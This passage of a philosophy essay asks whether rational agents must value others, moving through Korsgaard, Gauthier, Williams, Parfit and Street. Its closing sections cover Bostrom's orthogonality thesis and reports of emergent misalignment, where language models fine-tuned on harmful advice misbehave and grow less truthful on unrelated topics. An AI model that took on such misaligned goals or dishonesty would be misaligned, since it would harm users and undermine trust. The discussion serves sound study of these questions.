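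However, he can understand the question without taking the stranger's pain as a reason. To defend her king, a chess player must understand why her opponent wants to attack it, but his reason for attacking isn't a reason for her to let him.

### Caligula's answer

Gibbard discussed his coherent Caligula in a 1999 article on Korsgaard's lectures. This Caligula can accept the first four steps of her argument. He has reflected on his cruelty and endorses it, he sees himself as an emperor who may do as he likes, and he values his own power to choose. He also knows that his victims value themselves as much as he values himself.

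If a victim asks Caligula how he would like being tortured, he can say that he would hate it and would do anything to make it stop. He need not add that his torturer would have a reason to stop. If he would resent the torture as a wrong done to him simply as a person, his attitudes would conflict, and Korsgaard's argument would apply to him. It is therefore a good argument to use on most people, who do resent mistreatment and think others have reason not to hurt them. But it then depends on an attitude that Caligula can act without.

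Korsgaard could deny that a Mafioso is fully an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says she thinks he fails as a rational agent because he can't justify his conduct on universal principles. Without them, in her view, he lacks the unity that agency requires. Yet a Mafioso can seem more unified than many decent people. He may plan a murder for years, resist every temptation to abandon the plan, and keep his word to his associates even when doing so harms him greatly.

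Making morality part of the definition of agency also makes bad actions hard to explain. If someone who breaks the rules of agency isn't acting, just as someone who moves rooks diagonally isn't playing chess, then nobody ever acts badly. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* raises a related difficulty for Street, and suggests that it affects Korsgaard too. Suppose a woman at a café judges that she ought to have the soup and not the salad, and also that she ought to have the salad and not the soup. Street holds that judgements that conflict this plainly are not really judgements. But Street also thinks that a person's reasons come from her judgements, so the woman seems to have no reason to eat either, even though both would make a good lunch.

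Korsgaard can avoid this result by treating agency as a matter of degree. A house with a leaking roof is defective but still a house, and the Mafioso may likewise be a defective agent. But he can then ask why he should want to be a better agent.

### Gewirth on what every agent needs

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), Alan Gewirth argues that anyone who acts has a purpose that she regards as good enough to pursue. She can't pursue it, or any other purpose, without some freedom and well-being, which for Gewirth includes life and health, so she must regard freedom and well-being as necessary goods. Gewirth then argues that she must claim a *right* to them, because she can't accept that other people may take them away. Her only basis for this claim is that she is an agent with purposes. Since the same is true of everyone else who acts, she must grant them the same right or contradict herself.

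Gewirth claims that every agent must accept these rights from her own point of view, not that he can prove directly that people have them. Bernard Williams objected that she need not accept them. If two travellers are stranded in a desert with only enough water for one to survive, each will do what she can to get it, but neither has to think that the other ought to give it up. Defenders of Gewirth reply that if a traveller doesn't think the other *ought* to leave her the water, she must think the other *may* take it, which conflicts with her need for it. But she could have no opinion about what the other is permitted to do. An agent can want something badly, or even need it in order to do anything at all, without having a view about other people's duties.

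Caligula, for example, agrees that he needs freedom and well-being, which is why he employs a bodyguard. He needs his enemies to fail, but it doesn't matter to him whether they have a duty not to attack. Gewirth does establish that nearly every agent has reason to protect her own life, health and freedom for the sake of her other goals.

### Gauthier's bargain

David Gauthier tried in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) to show that self-interested people have reason to accept moral limits on what they do. He didn't argue that they are already committed to valuing one another. His central problem is the prisoner's dilemma, which doesn't have to involve prisoners. Suppose Carla and Dan fish the same lake for one season. Each can keep to an agreed quota or secretly overfish. In each cell of this table, Carla's payoff comes first:

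| | Dan keeps to the quota | Dan overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| Carla keeps to the quota | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Carla overfishes | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs are utilities, so they already include everything that Carla and Dan care about. If Dan keeps to the quota, Carla gets 5 by overfishing and 3 by keeping to it. If he overfishes, she gets 1 by overfishing and 0 by keeping to the quota. So whatever Dan does, she does better by overfishing, and the same is true of him. They both overfish and get 1 each, though they would each have got 3 if both had kept to the quota.

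Gauthier's solution is to ask which disposition best serves a person's interests. A straightforward maximiser does whatever is best for her in each situation. A constrained maximiser keeps agreements with people she expects to keep them too, and otherwise acts like a straightforward maximiser. If everyone's disposition is visible, constrained maximisers cooperate with each other and get 3, while straightforward maximisers never find a partner and get 1. A self-interested person would therefore choose to be a constrained maximiser.

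This result depends on how well people can judge one another. Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate 80 per cent of the time. When one of them meets a straightforward maximiser, she wrongly trusts him 10 per cent of the time. Her average payoff is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 with her own kind and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 with the others, or 1.75 overall. A straightforward maximiser gets 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 from constrained maximisers and 1 from his own kind, or 1.2 overall, so constrained maximisers do better. But if people do no better than tossing a coin when they decide whom to trust, a constrained maximiser averages only 1.25 and a straightforward one averages 2. Gauthier thinks people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance though not perfectly. Even if he is right about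 most people, a straightforward maximiser who is skilled at passing as a constrained one does best of all.

Even if it is rational to adopt the disposition, it doesn't follow that it is rational to act on it, just as with the disposition to be coherent. If Dan has already kept to the quota, Carla can still gain 2 by overfishing. Gauthier disagrees, holding that it is rational to act on a disposition that it was rational to adopt.

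Bargaining power also matters. Suppose Dan is much stronger than Carla and can seize her catch, so that without an agreement he gets 4 and she gets nothing. If cooperating would produce 6, he would lose by accepting 3 each. If they divide the gain of 2 equally, he gets 5 and she gets 1. Gauthier tries to rule out bargains like this by requiring people to start from a position that nobody has improved by making others worse off. His reason is that victims of force won't willingly keep the agreements that result. But Dan doesn't need Carla to be willing if he will always be stronger. Gauthier also accepts that animals fall outside a morality based on mutual advantage, so Eric couldn't owe the salmon anything, though he could owe something to the fishmonger.

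### Etiquette, and whether anyone can leave

Most people think moral rules apply to everyone, whether or not they benefit from obeying. In 1972 Philippa Foot argued that this doesn't show that everyone has a reason to obey them, because rules of etiquette also apply to people regardless of what they want. For example, an invitation written in the third person should be answered in the third person. This rule still applies to a man who doesn't care about etiquette, but few people think he has a reason to follow it. Foot challenged Kantians to explain how morality differs. Moral rules feel more binding, but that may be because people teach them more strictly. In her view, people who care about justice and about others have reason to be moral, and those who don't care may have none. She later changed her mind, but philosophers still have to answer her comparison with etiquette.

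Constitutivists can answer that a person may avoid formal society but can't avoid being an agent. In a 2006 article David Enoch replied by inventing the shmagent, a being very similar to an agent but without whatever aim or commitment constitutivists consider essential to agency. If Korsgaard says that nobody can act without trying to constitute herself as a unified agent, the shmagent says he is happy to perform "shmactions" instead. Enoch argues that the rules of agency, like those of chess, bind someone only if he has a reason to take part, and that the rules themselves can't supply that reason.

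Ferrero, drawing on Velleman, replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, people exercise agency in everything they do intentionally, including playing chess and giving it up. Second, people can stop playing chess while they consider whether it is worth playing, but they can't suspend their agency while they consider whether to be agents, because weighing reasons is part of what agents do. Even someone deliberating about suicide is trying to find out whether she has good enough reason for it. Some beings are indifferent to agency, but they don't threaten constitutivism because they can't argue about agency, even if, like a parrot, they could learn to recite the shmagent's speech.

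Enoch anticipated this reply. He says that even if he can't leave the game of agency, he can play half-heartedly and under protest, without accepting its aims as his own. Ferrero answers that a person forced at gunpoint to play chess can merely pretend to play, but no one can merely pretend to be an agent, because pretending is itself an intentional act.

Enoch has another answer, which doesn't require anyone to be a shmagent. He thinks sceptical arguments expose tensions among beliefs that ordinary people already hold, so showing that nobody could be a sceptic wouldn't refute the arguments. Ferrero concedes that constitutivism disarms this kind of sceptic without refuting him, but thinks that is enough. The concession seems important, because being unable to leave a chess tournament wouldn't by itself give a man a reason to care about winning. Ferrero can reply that the man could still judge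 chess by standards from outside it, whereas nobody can do this with agency. But that shows only that people can't avoid using agency's standards when they ask for reasons, not that those standards are correct.

Other philosophers deny that constitutivism requires a reason to be an agent. Paakkunainen argues in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* (2018) that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons even if there is no reason to be an agent. Silverstein thinks in *The Shmagency Question* (2015) that philosophers have greatly overestimated the objection, and denies that agency must be able to justify itself for its basic norm to have authority.

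### Which values are left

Even if these replies succeed, they don't show which values agents have to accept. Ferrero leaves that question open. On his broad definition, Caligula is an agent, since he responds to what he takes to be reasons and can explain them. Velleman thinks agents aim to make sense to themselves, but Caligula makes sense to himself when he tortures people, because he knows he loves cruelty.

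A broad definition of agency makes agency hard to escape but doesn't exclude Caligula, so a constitutivist could adopt a narrower definition that includes respect for other people. Caligula would then be a shmagent. This is a problem for the constitutivist because he could still deliberate, argue and carry out his plans without being an agent in the narrower sense. Ferrero allows that a close similarity between agents and shmagents could count against a particular theory's conception of agency, though not against constitutivism in general.

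The strategy therefore shows at most that agents must have some goals, treat some considerations as reasons, and meet modest requirements of coherence, such as taking the means to their ends. It doesn't show that they must have any particular final goal.

Almost any agent has reason to want life, health, freedom, knowledge and other people's cooperation, because they help with nearly every goal. Researchers have made the same point about artificial agents. But an agent who wants these things only as means has no reason to keep them once they stop being useful, and no reason to protect anyone else's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a madman who wants above all to set off a nuclear war and knows which button will do it. He has reason to stay alive and free until he presses the button. If he cares about nothing else, he has no reason to stay alive afterwards, and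 he never had a reason to care whether anyone else survived.

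## Reasons that do not depend on desires, and the use of the word "irrational"

Desire-based theories of reasons hold that all of a person's reasons come from what they want, so the madman would have no reason to care whether anyone else survives. On these theories, the fact that the button will kill millions of people counts against pressing it only for someone who has a desire that sparing them would serve. Value-based theories hold that some things, such as suffering, give people reasons whatever they want, and that sensible desires are responses to those reasons. Philosophers often call the first view subjectivism and the second objectivism. Many objectivists are realists about reasons. Wallace and Kiesewetter describe realists as thinking that facts about what people have reason to do come before their deliberations and don't depend on them.

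The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) traces much of the interest in this dispute to three claims that are hard to hold together. The first is that some actions are wrong for everyone, whatever they want. The second is that if an action is wrong for someone, he has a reason not to do it. The third is that he has a reason only if acting on it would serve one of his desires. If Hitler had no desire that sparing his victims would have served, the last two claims imply that it wasn't wrong for him to order genocide. Foot gave up the second claim when she compared morality with etiquette, and objectivists give up the third. Others give up the first because they think either that morality is relative or that all moral claims are false.

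### Williams on internal reasons

The philosopher Bernard Williams's *Internal and external reasons* (1979) gives the best-known argument that a person's reasons depend on their motives. One of its examples is Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story. Owen's family tell him that he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but he hates everything about military life. On what Williams calls the internal reading, "Owen has a reason to enlist" is true only if enlisting would serve some motive of Owen's. On the external reading, it can be true whatever his motives are. Owen's family must mean the claim externally, since they wouldn't withdraw it if they learned that he had no such motive. Williams doubts that claims about reasons are ever true on the external reading.

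Internal reasons depend on a person's motives, which for Williams include loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and habits of evaluation as well as ordinary desires. None of these has to be selfish. People can also be wrong about what they have reason to do. A man who wants a gin and tonic, for example, has no reason to drink from a bottle that he thinks holds gin but actually holds petrol. In a later essay, quoted in Wilson's *Internal Reasons and the Limits of Philosophy* (2016), Williams wrote that someone has a reason to do something only if he could reach that conclusion "by a sound deliberative route from the motivations he already has".

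A sound deliberative route can involve much more than finding means to ends. Someone can look for the most convenient way to get what she wants, fit two plans into the same week, decide which of two conflicting aims matters more to her, or work out what would make for an entertaining evening. She can also imagine in detail what some change would be like, and may then stop wanting it or start wanting something new. Williams accepts that there is no sharp line between rational thought and conversion, so it will sometimes be unclear whether a person has a reason.

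But the route has to start from motives the person already has. Williams considers a man who needs medicine and shows no interest in his health. If his indifference doesn't rest on a false belief, and no deliberation could lead him out of it, he has no internal reason to take the medicine. Williams adds that we can seldom know all this about anyone. When we tell such a man that he has a reason, we usually suspect that at some level he wants to be well.

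The argument against external reasons starts from the premise that if something is a reason for action, someone must be able to act for that reason, and it would then help to explain what he did. An external reason is supposed to exist even if Owen has no motive to enlist, so its existence alone could never explain his enlisting, though his believing in it could. Owen doesn't believe in it yet. The defender of external reasons needs him to acquire the belief, and the motive that comes with it, by deliberating correctly, and not just because his family gave a stirring speech. But if he could do this from the motives he has now, the reason was already internal, and if he couldn't, he has no starting point for the deliberation.

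An objectivist can reply that a rational person is disposed to do whatever she believes she has reason to do, so she needs no other motive. Williams thinks this only postpones the problem, because it doesn't explain the content of her belief that she has an external reason, or what could make that belief true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead criticizes Williams's premise that people must be able to act for their reasons. If this means only that they would do so if they were fully rational or virtuous, most objectivists can accept it, but it doesn't tie reasons to anyone's present motives. If it means that their present motives could lead them to act, it assumes what Williams set out to prove. We could also think of a reason as something that explains why an action is worth doing, rather than why a person would do it, and it can do that whether or not it moves anyone.

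Objectivists also compare reasons for action with reasons for belief. A husband who can't bear to think that his wife is having an affair still has reason to believe it if the evidence is strong enough. If reasons for belief don't depend on what people want, it seems arbitrary to insist that reasons for action must. A subjectivist can answer that belief aims at truth while action aims at satisfying a desire. But an objectivist will say that action aims at doing what is worth doing, so the subjectivist has to argue for the claim that it aims at satisfying a desire.

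### The husband who does not care

Williams's hardest case is also about a marriage. He imagines telling a man that he has a reason to be nicer to his wife, because she is his wife. The man answers that he doesn't care, and further discussion reveals no motive that could lead him to treat her better. Williams is willing to call him selfish, cruel and inconsiderate, and to say that things would be better if he changed. But he can't see what we would add by insisting that the man has a reason to change, except the suggestion that the man is irrational, which Williams calls bluff.

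We blame the man for neglecting his wife, and blaming someone seems to imply that he had a reason to act differently. Gardner quotes Williams on this remaining difficulty in *Why Blame?*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williams's solution is that blame can create the reason. If the man wants other people's respect, their blame gives him a motive to improve. Critics object that whether blame is appropriate should depend on what he deserves, not on whether it works. Williams's solution also doesn't cover a man who doesn't care what anyone thinks of him.

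Wilson suggests that a reason need only depend on somebody's motives, which can be those of the person offering it. On her account, we can properly offer the husband our reasons even if he denies that they are reasons. This fits how people talk, since they most often urge reasons on those who seem not to care. But it gives the objectivist very little. Our concern for the wife explains why we speak up, but it does not show that her unhappiness counts against anything from the husband's point of view.

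### Agony next month

Parfit thought that desire-based theories fail even when nobody else is involved. In *On What Matters* (2011), he asks us to imagine someone who knows that he will be in agony later unless he acts now. Suppose he could prevent it by taking a pill. He fully understands what the agony will be like, but he has no desire now to avoid it, the pill wouldn't help him get anything else he wants, and further thought wouldn't change his mind. On most desire-based theories, he has no reason to take the pill. Parfit thinks the man obviously has one, and concludes that these theories are false. The case counts against them even if no such person exists, because a theory of what reasons depend on has to be right about possible people too.

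*Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* (Shemmer 2020) reviews several subjectivist replies. Some subjectivists, including Street, accept that the man has no reason to take the pill now, but they can add that he will have an excellent reason to want the agony to stop once it has started. Someone who shares Parfit's reaction will find this view hard to believe, but, as with Future Tuesday Indifference, that reaction won't convince anyone who lacks it.

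David Sobel agrees with Parfit that the man has a reason, but thinks a subjectivist can explain it. In his view, a person in agony by definition dislikes it, and disliking it is a kind of desire that it stop. The man will therefore have a reason next month to be free of the agony. Sobel adds a principle that if someone will later have a reason to get something, he has a reason now to help bring it about. He compares this principle with the requirement to take the means to one's ends, which subjectivists already apply to everyone.

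Sobel defends the principle by saying that it serves the agent's concerns. Shemmer objects that this assumes future concerns already count today. Sobel also points out that the man who will suffer next month is the same person who could take the pill. But a birthday ten years from now will be mine too, and I have no reason to celebrate it today. The principle also seems to require too much. If a scholar will one day lose all her intellectual interests and live only for money, it isn't clear that she must start working towards her fortune now.

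Shemmer thinks that future reasons only sometimes count now. He argues that people often misjudge what they care about, so they have reason to protect themselves by adopting fairly stable policies towards their futures. For example, a young mountaineer who walks along cliff edges without a rope may be wrong when he says he couldn't care less about ending up in a wheelchair. This argument applies to the mountaineer but not to Parfit's man, who isn't wrong about what he cares about. A subjectivist must either adopt a principle like Sobel's or accept that Parfit's man has no reason to take the pill.

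Even if Parfit wins this argument, it concerns only a person's own pain. Sobel's principle gives Caligula reasons based only on what he himself will want later, not on what his victims will want. An objectivist can add that the victims' agony is just as bad as Caligula's own. But egoists think it matters who feels a pain, so they can accept everything Parfit says about the pill and still reject this addition.

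### Where our values came from

Street has a more general objection to reasons that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), she argues that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Ancestors who cared about their children, returned favours and avoided injury left more descendants than those who didn't. This would have happened whether or not there were independent facts about what people have reason to do. Under other conditions, selection would have produced other values. Darwin thought that if people were reared under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

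A realist has to say how these evolutionary pressures are related to the facts about reasons. If they are unrelated, it would be a remarkable coincidence for selection to have left us with roughly the right values. Reflection can't easily correct any errors, because people test each value against others with the same history. The realist could say instead that selection favoured ancestors who were good at detecting reasons, much as it favoured those who could spot predators. But a simpler explanation is that selection favoured caring for children because it helps them survive, whether or not anyone has an independent reason to do it. Street concludes that realists should give up the idea that facts about reasons are independent of what people value, because there is no coincidence to explain if reasons depend on their values.

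David Enoch, who invented the shmagent, has also defended realism against this challenge. He assumes that survival and reproduction are at least somewhat good. Selection pushed our ancestors towards valuing whatever helped them survive and reproduce. What people value would then tend to match what is good because both are connected with survival, even though neither caused the other. Critics object that Enoch's assumption is itself a claim about what is good, which is the sort of claim in doubt. He can answer that nobody could show that eyesight is reliable without relying on observation at some point, and few people consider that a reason to distrust their eyes.

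That seems fair, but a philosopher among Darwin's bee-like people could use the same argument. She could assume that the survival of the hive is good and conclude that selection had guided her people towards the truth about killing their brothers. Enoch could reply that her assumption is wrong or that she has misapplied it. But his explanation shows only that a realist can consistently trust her own values. It doesn't show which of the two peoples has the better values, and a sceptic was hoping for more than consistency. Street's challenge doesn't show that Caligula's values are sound, either. If it succeeds, it removes the standard by which a realist would call them mistaken.

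### Whether Caligula is irrational

If the objectivists are right, the agony of Caligula's victims is a decisive reason for him to stop torturing them, whatever he wants. It doesn't follow that he is irrational, since Lois had a decisive reason not to eat her fish and wasn't irrational when she ate it. Williams first wrote as if anyone who believes in external reasons must call people irrational for ignoring them. He later conceded to the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon that such people might be unreasonable rather than irrational.

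Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), reserves "irrational" for people who fail to do or believe what they themselves judge they have reason to do or believe. Wallace and Kiesewetter describe someone who reads a mystery novel for another hour while judging that he ought to go back to his conference paper. He is irrational in Scanlon's sense, but Caligula, who tortures people and thinks he has every reason to, is not. Scanlon is an objectivist about reasons, so he can say that Caligula is terribly wrong about them, but he would attribute the error to something other than irrationality.

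This narrow use of "irrational" is awkward when applied to beliefs. Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe a baseball fan who believes that the Orioles will win today because she honestly overestimates how strong her evidence is. She believes exactly what she judges she has reason to believe, so on Scanlon's account she isn't irrational. The same goes for a sincere believer in astrology. Most epistemologists would call both irrational, and Kiesewetter and Worsnip report that the narrow account has far fewer supporters in epistemology than in ethics.

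John Broome argues for using "irrational" narrowly, because he thinks a person's rationality depends only on what is in her mind. If Lois's fish had been free of salmonella, her reasons would have been different but her mind would have been the same, so he concludes that rationality can't consist in responding to reasons. Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord reply that it consists in responding to the reasons within a person's reach. The salmonella was beyond Lois's reach, but Caligula can hear the screaming, so if his victims' agony is a decisive reason to stop, he is irrational to carry on. Lord adds that a reason is within someone's reach only if he can treat it as a reason. That could excuse a Caligula who can't see another person's pain as counting against anything, and it seems strange that becoming a worse person could make him more rational.

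Kiesewetter also uses this account to explain incoherence. On his view, people are incoherent when their attitudes guarantee that they have failed to respond to some reason. If someone believes both that it is raining and that it isn't, at least one of those beliefs must be unsupported, whatever her evidence. Critics offer the counterexample of a woman who may equally well go to the supermarket or stay at home. She intends to go and rightly believes that she must get on her bike to do so, but she doesn't intend to get on her bike. Her intention, her belief and her lack of a further intention each seem permissible on their own, but together they are plainly incoherent. Worsnip therefore treats coherence and responding to reasons as separate standards of rationality. Caligula meets the first but, like Ben, fails the second unless he has a good excuse for his moral error.

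Michael Titelbaum argues in *Rationality's Fixed Point* (2015) that mistakes about what rationality requires are irrational. Suppose a juror's evidence requires her to believe that the defendant is guilty, but an eminent logician wrongly tells her that believing this on such evidence is irrational. If she could rationally trust him, rationality would require her to believe the defendant is guilty while allowing her to think that belief irrational. Titelbaum holds that nobody can rationally hold both beliefs, so she can't rationally trust the logician about this. Opponents reply that an expert's word can make a false belief rational on almost every other subject, and that rationality should be no exception.

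Titelbaum's claim covers mistakes about rationality, which may not include mistakes about morality. It therefore applies to Caligula only if rationality requires people to respond to others' agony. In that case, Caligula's belief that he may rationally ignore their agony is irrational too.

The table applies each account to a Caligula who knows all the facts and whose attitudes are consistent. The third column shows the result if his victims' agony is a decisive reason for him to stop, and the fourth shows the result if his reasons depend entirely on what he wants.

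| Account | Who is irrational | If the agony is a reason for him | If his reasons depend on his desires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanlon | People who go against their own judgement of their reasons | Not irrational, but wrong about his reasons | Not irrational |
| Kiesewetter and Lord | People who fail to respond to reasons within their reach | Irrational, unless the reason is beyond his reach | Not irrational |
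| Worsnip | People who are incoherent, or who fail to respond to the reasons they have | Coherent, but substantively irrational unless he has an excuse | Not irrational by either standard |
| Titelbaum | Among others, people who are mistaken about what rationality requires | Irrational if rationality requires him to respond to the agony | Not irrational |

All the entries in the last column are the same. Calling Caligula irrational requires both a broad use of the word and an objectivist theory of reasons.

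### What ordinary speakers mean

Philosophers argue over the word "rational", but other people seem to use two words, "rational" and "reasonable", with different meanings. Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues (2020), in *Folk standards of sound judgment*, asked 239 online workers for the first three characteristics that came to mind of people who behave rationally and of people who behave reasonably. They described both as thoughtful, calm and intelligent, but associated rational people more with logic and the suppression of emotion, and reasonable people more with honesty, kindness and fairness. The researchers then looked at the hundred nouns that most often follow each word in more than five billion words of online news. Of the nouns after "rational", 33 per cent concerned individuals or abstract matters and 4 per cent concerned other people or changing circumstances. After "reasonable", the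 figures were 6 and 40 per cent.

Grossmann and colleagues also used economic games. In one, a player decides how much of ten dollars to share with a stranger, who has to accept the offer. In three experiments, with 548 and 986 online workers and 207 students, participants expected a reasonable person to share between 7 and 20 per cent more than a rational one. The difference persisted when the researchers asked about "unreasonable" and "irrational" people instead. In a prisoner's dilemma, 303 of 387 participants expected a reasonable person to cooperate, but only 190 expected a rational person to. A study of about 600 people in Pakistan found the same difference in sharing among street merchants and villagers who mostly barter, though it was weaker and statistically uncertain among bank staff.

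The participants distinguished being reasonable from being kind. They thought it reasonable, though not kind, for a player who had cooperated and been cheated to stop cooperating. When 291 people chose who should act in negotiations and legal disputes, they tended to want a rational person on their own side and a reasonable one on the other.

These results favour the way Scanlon and the Humeans use the word "irrational". Most of these participants would probably find it more natural to call Caligula unreasonable than irrational. But the games were about sharing and cooperating for money or raffle tickets, and the researchers didn't ask whether a goal could be irrational in itself. The participants can't have taken "rational" to mean just "selfish", since nearly half expected a rational person to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. A survey of how people use the word can't settle whether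 Caligula has a reason to stop.

### The disagreement behind the word

Scanlon, Kiesewetter and Worsnip could all agree on a description of Caligula that doesn't use the word "irrational": his attitudes fit together, he does what he thinks he has reason to do, and he ignores an obvious and decisive reason. Whether to call him irrational is then largely a choice of label. Parfit used the label broadly, counting anything open to rational criticism as irrational to some degree, but he and Scanlon mostly agree about what is wrong with people like Caligula.

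Agreement about whether to call someone irrational can also hide a disagreement about his reasons. Scanlon and Williams would both decline to call Caligula irrational. But Scanlon thinks the victims' agony is a decisive reason for him to stop, while Williams thinks it may give him no reason at all, and no definition of "irrational" will settle that disagreement. The case of the woman who doesn't get on her bike also raises a question about more than the word, because Kiesewetter has to find some reason she has failed to respond to and Worsnip doesn't. The juror's case does too, since whether she may trust the logician affects what she should believe.

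The choice of label still matters in an argument. The man with the mystery novel can accept the criticism by his own standards. Someone who calls Caligula irrational may mean only that he ignores a decisive reason, but she will seem to imply that he would see his mistake if he thought harder. An objectivist doesn't have to claim this, because on her view the reason exists even if no amount of thought would lead him to recognise it. A subjectivist who wants to say that Caligula has a reason to stop does have to claim that more thought would change his mind. Michael Smith believes it would, because he predicts that fully informed people who resolved the conflicts among their desires would all come to want the same things.

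## Whether competence and goals can vary independently

If Michael Smith is right in his prediction about people who know all the facts and have resolved the conflicts among their desires, a Caligula who kept learning and thinking would eventually stop wanting to hurt anyone. By contrast, Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defends the orthogonality thesis, the thesis that a possible mind could combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal. He pictures a graph with intelligence and goals on orthogonal axes, meaning axes at right angles, and thinks an agent could occupy almost any point on it.

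He writes mainly about machines, because they need not share the drives that people and animals evolved. A machine's only goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or, in the now standard example of the paperclip maximiser, to make as many paperclips as possible.

### What the thesis claims

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This leaves out some of what many people would include, such as good judgement about what is worth doing. He defines it this way because he wants to work out what powerful systems would do, and a system that plans well can change the world whether or not its goal is sensible. The definition also lets him avoid the dispute about the word "rational", so he takes no stand on whether Parfit's hedonist is irrational. The hedonist can still be intelligent in Bostrom's sense, because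 he can plan his week of operations as skilfully as anyone.

Bostrom's thesis is about which agents could exist, so it differs from the claim that no final goal is irrational in itself. Someone who thinks Caligula's goal is irrational can accept that a brilliant planner might have it. A Humean could reject Bostrom's thesis if she believed that very clever minds always happen to become kind.

The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, says the thesis is false taken literally, because no agent could function if describing its goal took five planets' worth of material, or if it needed twenty years each time it checked its goal. He defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent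 agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal isn't too complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. He considers only highly intelligent agents because it is always possible to make an agent less intelligent.

### Arguments that such agents are possible

One of Bostrom's arguments draws on Hume's view that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. If Hume is right, an agent won't acquire a new final goal just by learning more. This would answer critics who expect a sufficiently intelligent agent to form beliefs about what is good and then want it. But many philosophers reject Hume's view, so Bostrom describes three ways in which competence and goals could vary independently even if Hume is wrong. An agent's beliefs about what is good might motivate it, but always less than its desire for paperclips. An agent might become extremely intelligent without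 ever forming such beliefs. Or someone might build a system that had nothing like beliefs and desires but still steered the world towards a chosen result.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis requires only that some agent could combine a given level of intelligence with a given goal, so a critic has to show that no agent could. The thesis doesn't require a desire to keep its strength as an agent becomes more intelligent, and Bostrom doesn't show that it would. A drug addict might lose her craving if a treatment made her much cleverer, but that wouldn't show that no agent could have both the craving and the intelligence.

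Armstrong tries to show how much such a critic would have to believe. He starts with AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, which chooses whatever actions it expects to bring the most reward. The reward can be tied to anything measurable, such as the number of paperclips. No real computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines giving a similar agent the task of designing a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. If the designer could succeed, the machine is possible even though its designer isn't. Someone who denies the thesis must say that, for some goals, the designer would fail, a human society would fail after a million years of trying, and no training or evolutionary pressure could produce the machine.

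The AIXI argument may not persuade a critic, because AIXI's design already treats the goal as a separate, replaceable part. Armstrong has a better argument, based on oracles, which are machines that accurately predict the consequences of actions. Suppose an engineer connects an oracle to a machine of ordinary human ability whose goal is to make paperclips. The machine queries the oracle about each available action, then takes the one predicted to produce the most paperclips. Together they form a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser. A critic who denies that this is possible must say either that nobody could build an oracle or that nobody could use its predictions for the wrong goals. The second claim is hard to believe, because knowledge of poisons is as useful to a poisoner as to a doctor.

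Armstrong also argues against the idea that all very intelligent machines would end up with similar goals. He quotes an online commentator who asked how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. Designers, he says, would want their machines to keep their original goals and would try to prevent any drift they foresaw.

### Possible and likely

None of this shows that paperclip maximisers are likely. Bostrom says in a footnote that his thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that giving a very intelligent machine a particular goal might be hard in practice. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises people for defending the claim about possibility and then arguing as if they had shown likelihood, which makes hostile AI seem more probable than the arguments justify. The criticism is fair when people do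 this. The only lesson Armstrong draws for designers is that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, so they will have to work on the goals separately.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. The paper argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This may well be true of animals, but the orthogonality thesis is about all possible minds, including those that didn't evolve. The argument is a better objection to predictions about particular machines, because a machine's history may also tie its abilities to certain values.

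Language models are useful here because researchers can train a model further and see what changes. In an effect called emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples begins to misbehave on unrelated subjects too. According to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), researchers have produced this effect by training models on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports.

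*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested whether training 12 open models on a task made them misbehave outside it, and found this effect consistently in only two. It was concentrated among DeepSeek and Qwen models with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The models mastered the task before they began to misbehave elsewhere. In most cases, stopping the training early prevented the wider misbehaviour and kept over 90 per cent of their performance on the task. So versions of a model saved at different points in training can be similarly good at a task but behave very differently outside it.

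This fits the view that competence and values can vary independently, but it is weak evidence for Bostrom's thesis. Skill at one task isn't general ability. The overtrained models also became less truthful, which might reflect a change in their values or a loss of ability. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) argues that researchers need to measure the change that training causes separately from any loss of capability, and says existing tests don't do this. It is also unclear whether a model that gives worse answers has acquired a new final goal. Even if it has, these experiments changed the conduct of only a few existing systems, and can't show whether an agent that planned almost perfectly could have any possible goal. If anything, they suggest that goals are hard to change one at a time, since training on bad medical advice changed much else, and researchers still disagree about why.

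### Would a capable agent discover what is right?

Many people expect a sufficiently intelligent agent to discover moral truths and act on them. According to Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, this would require three claims to be true: there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's goals, every sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels the agent to act accordingly. Philosophers dispute each of these claims. Häggström doubts that all three are true but doesn't rule it out.

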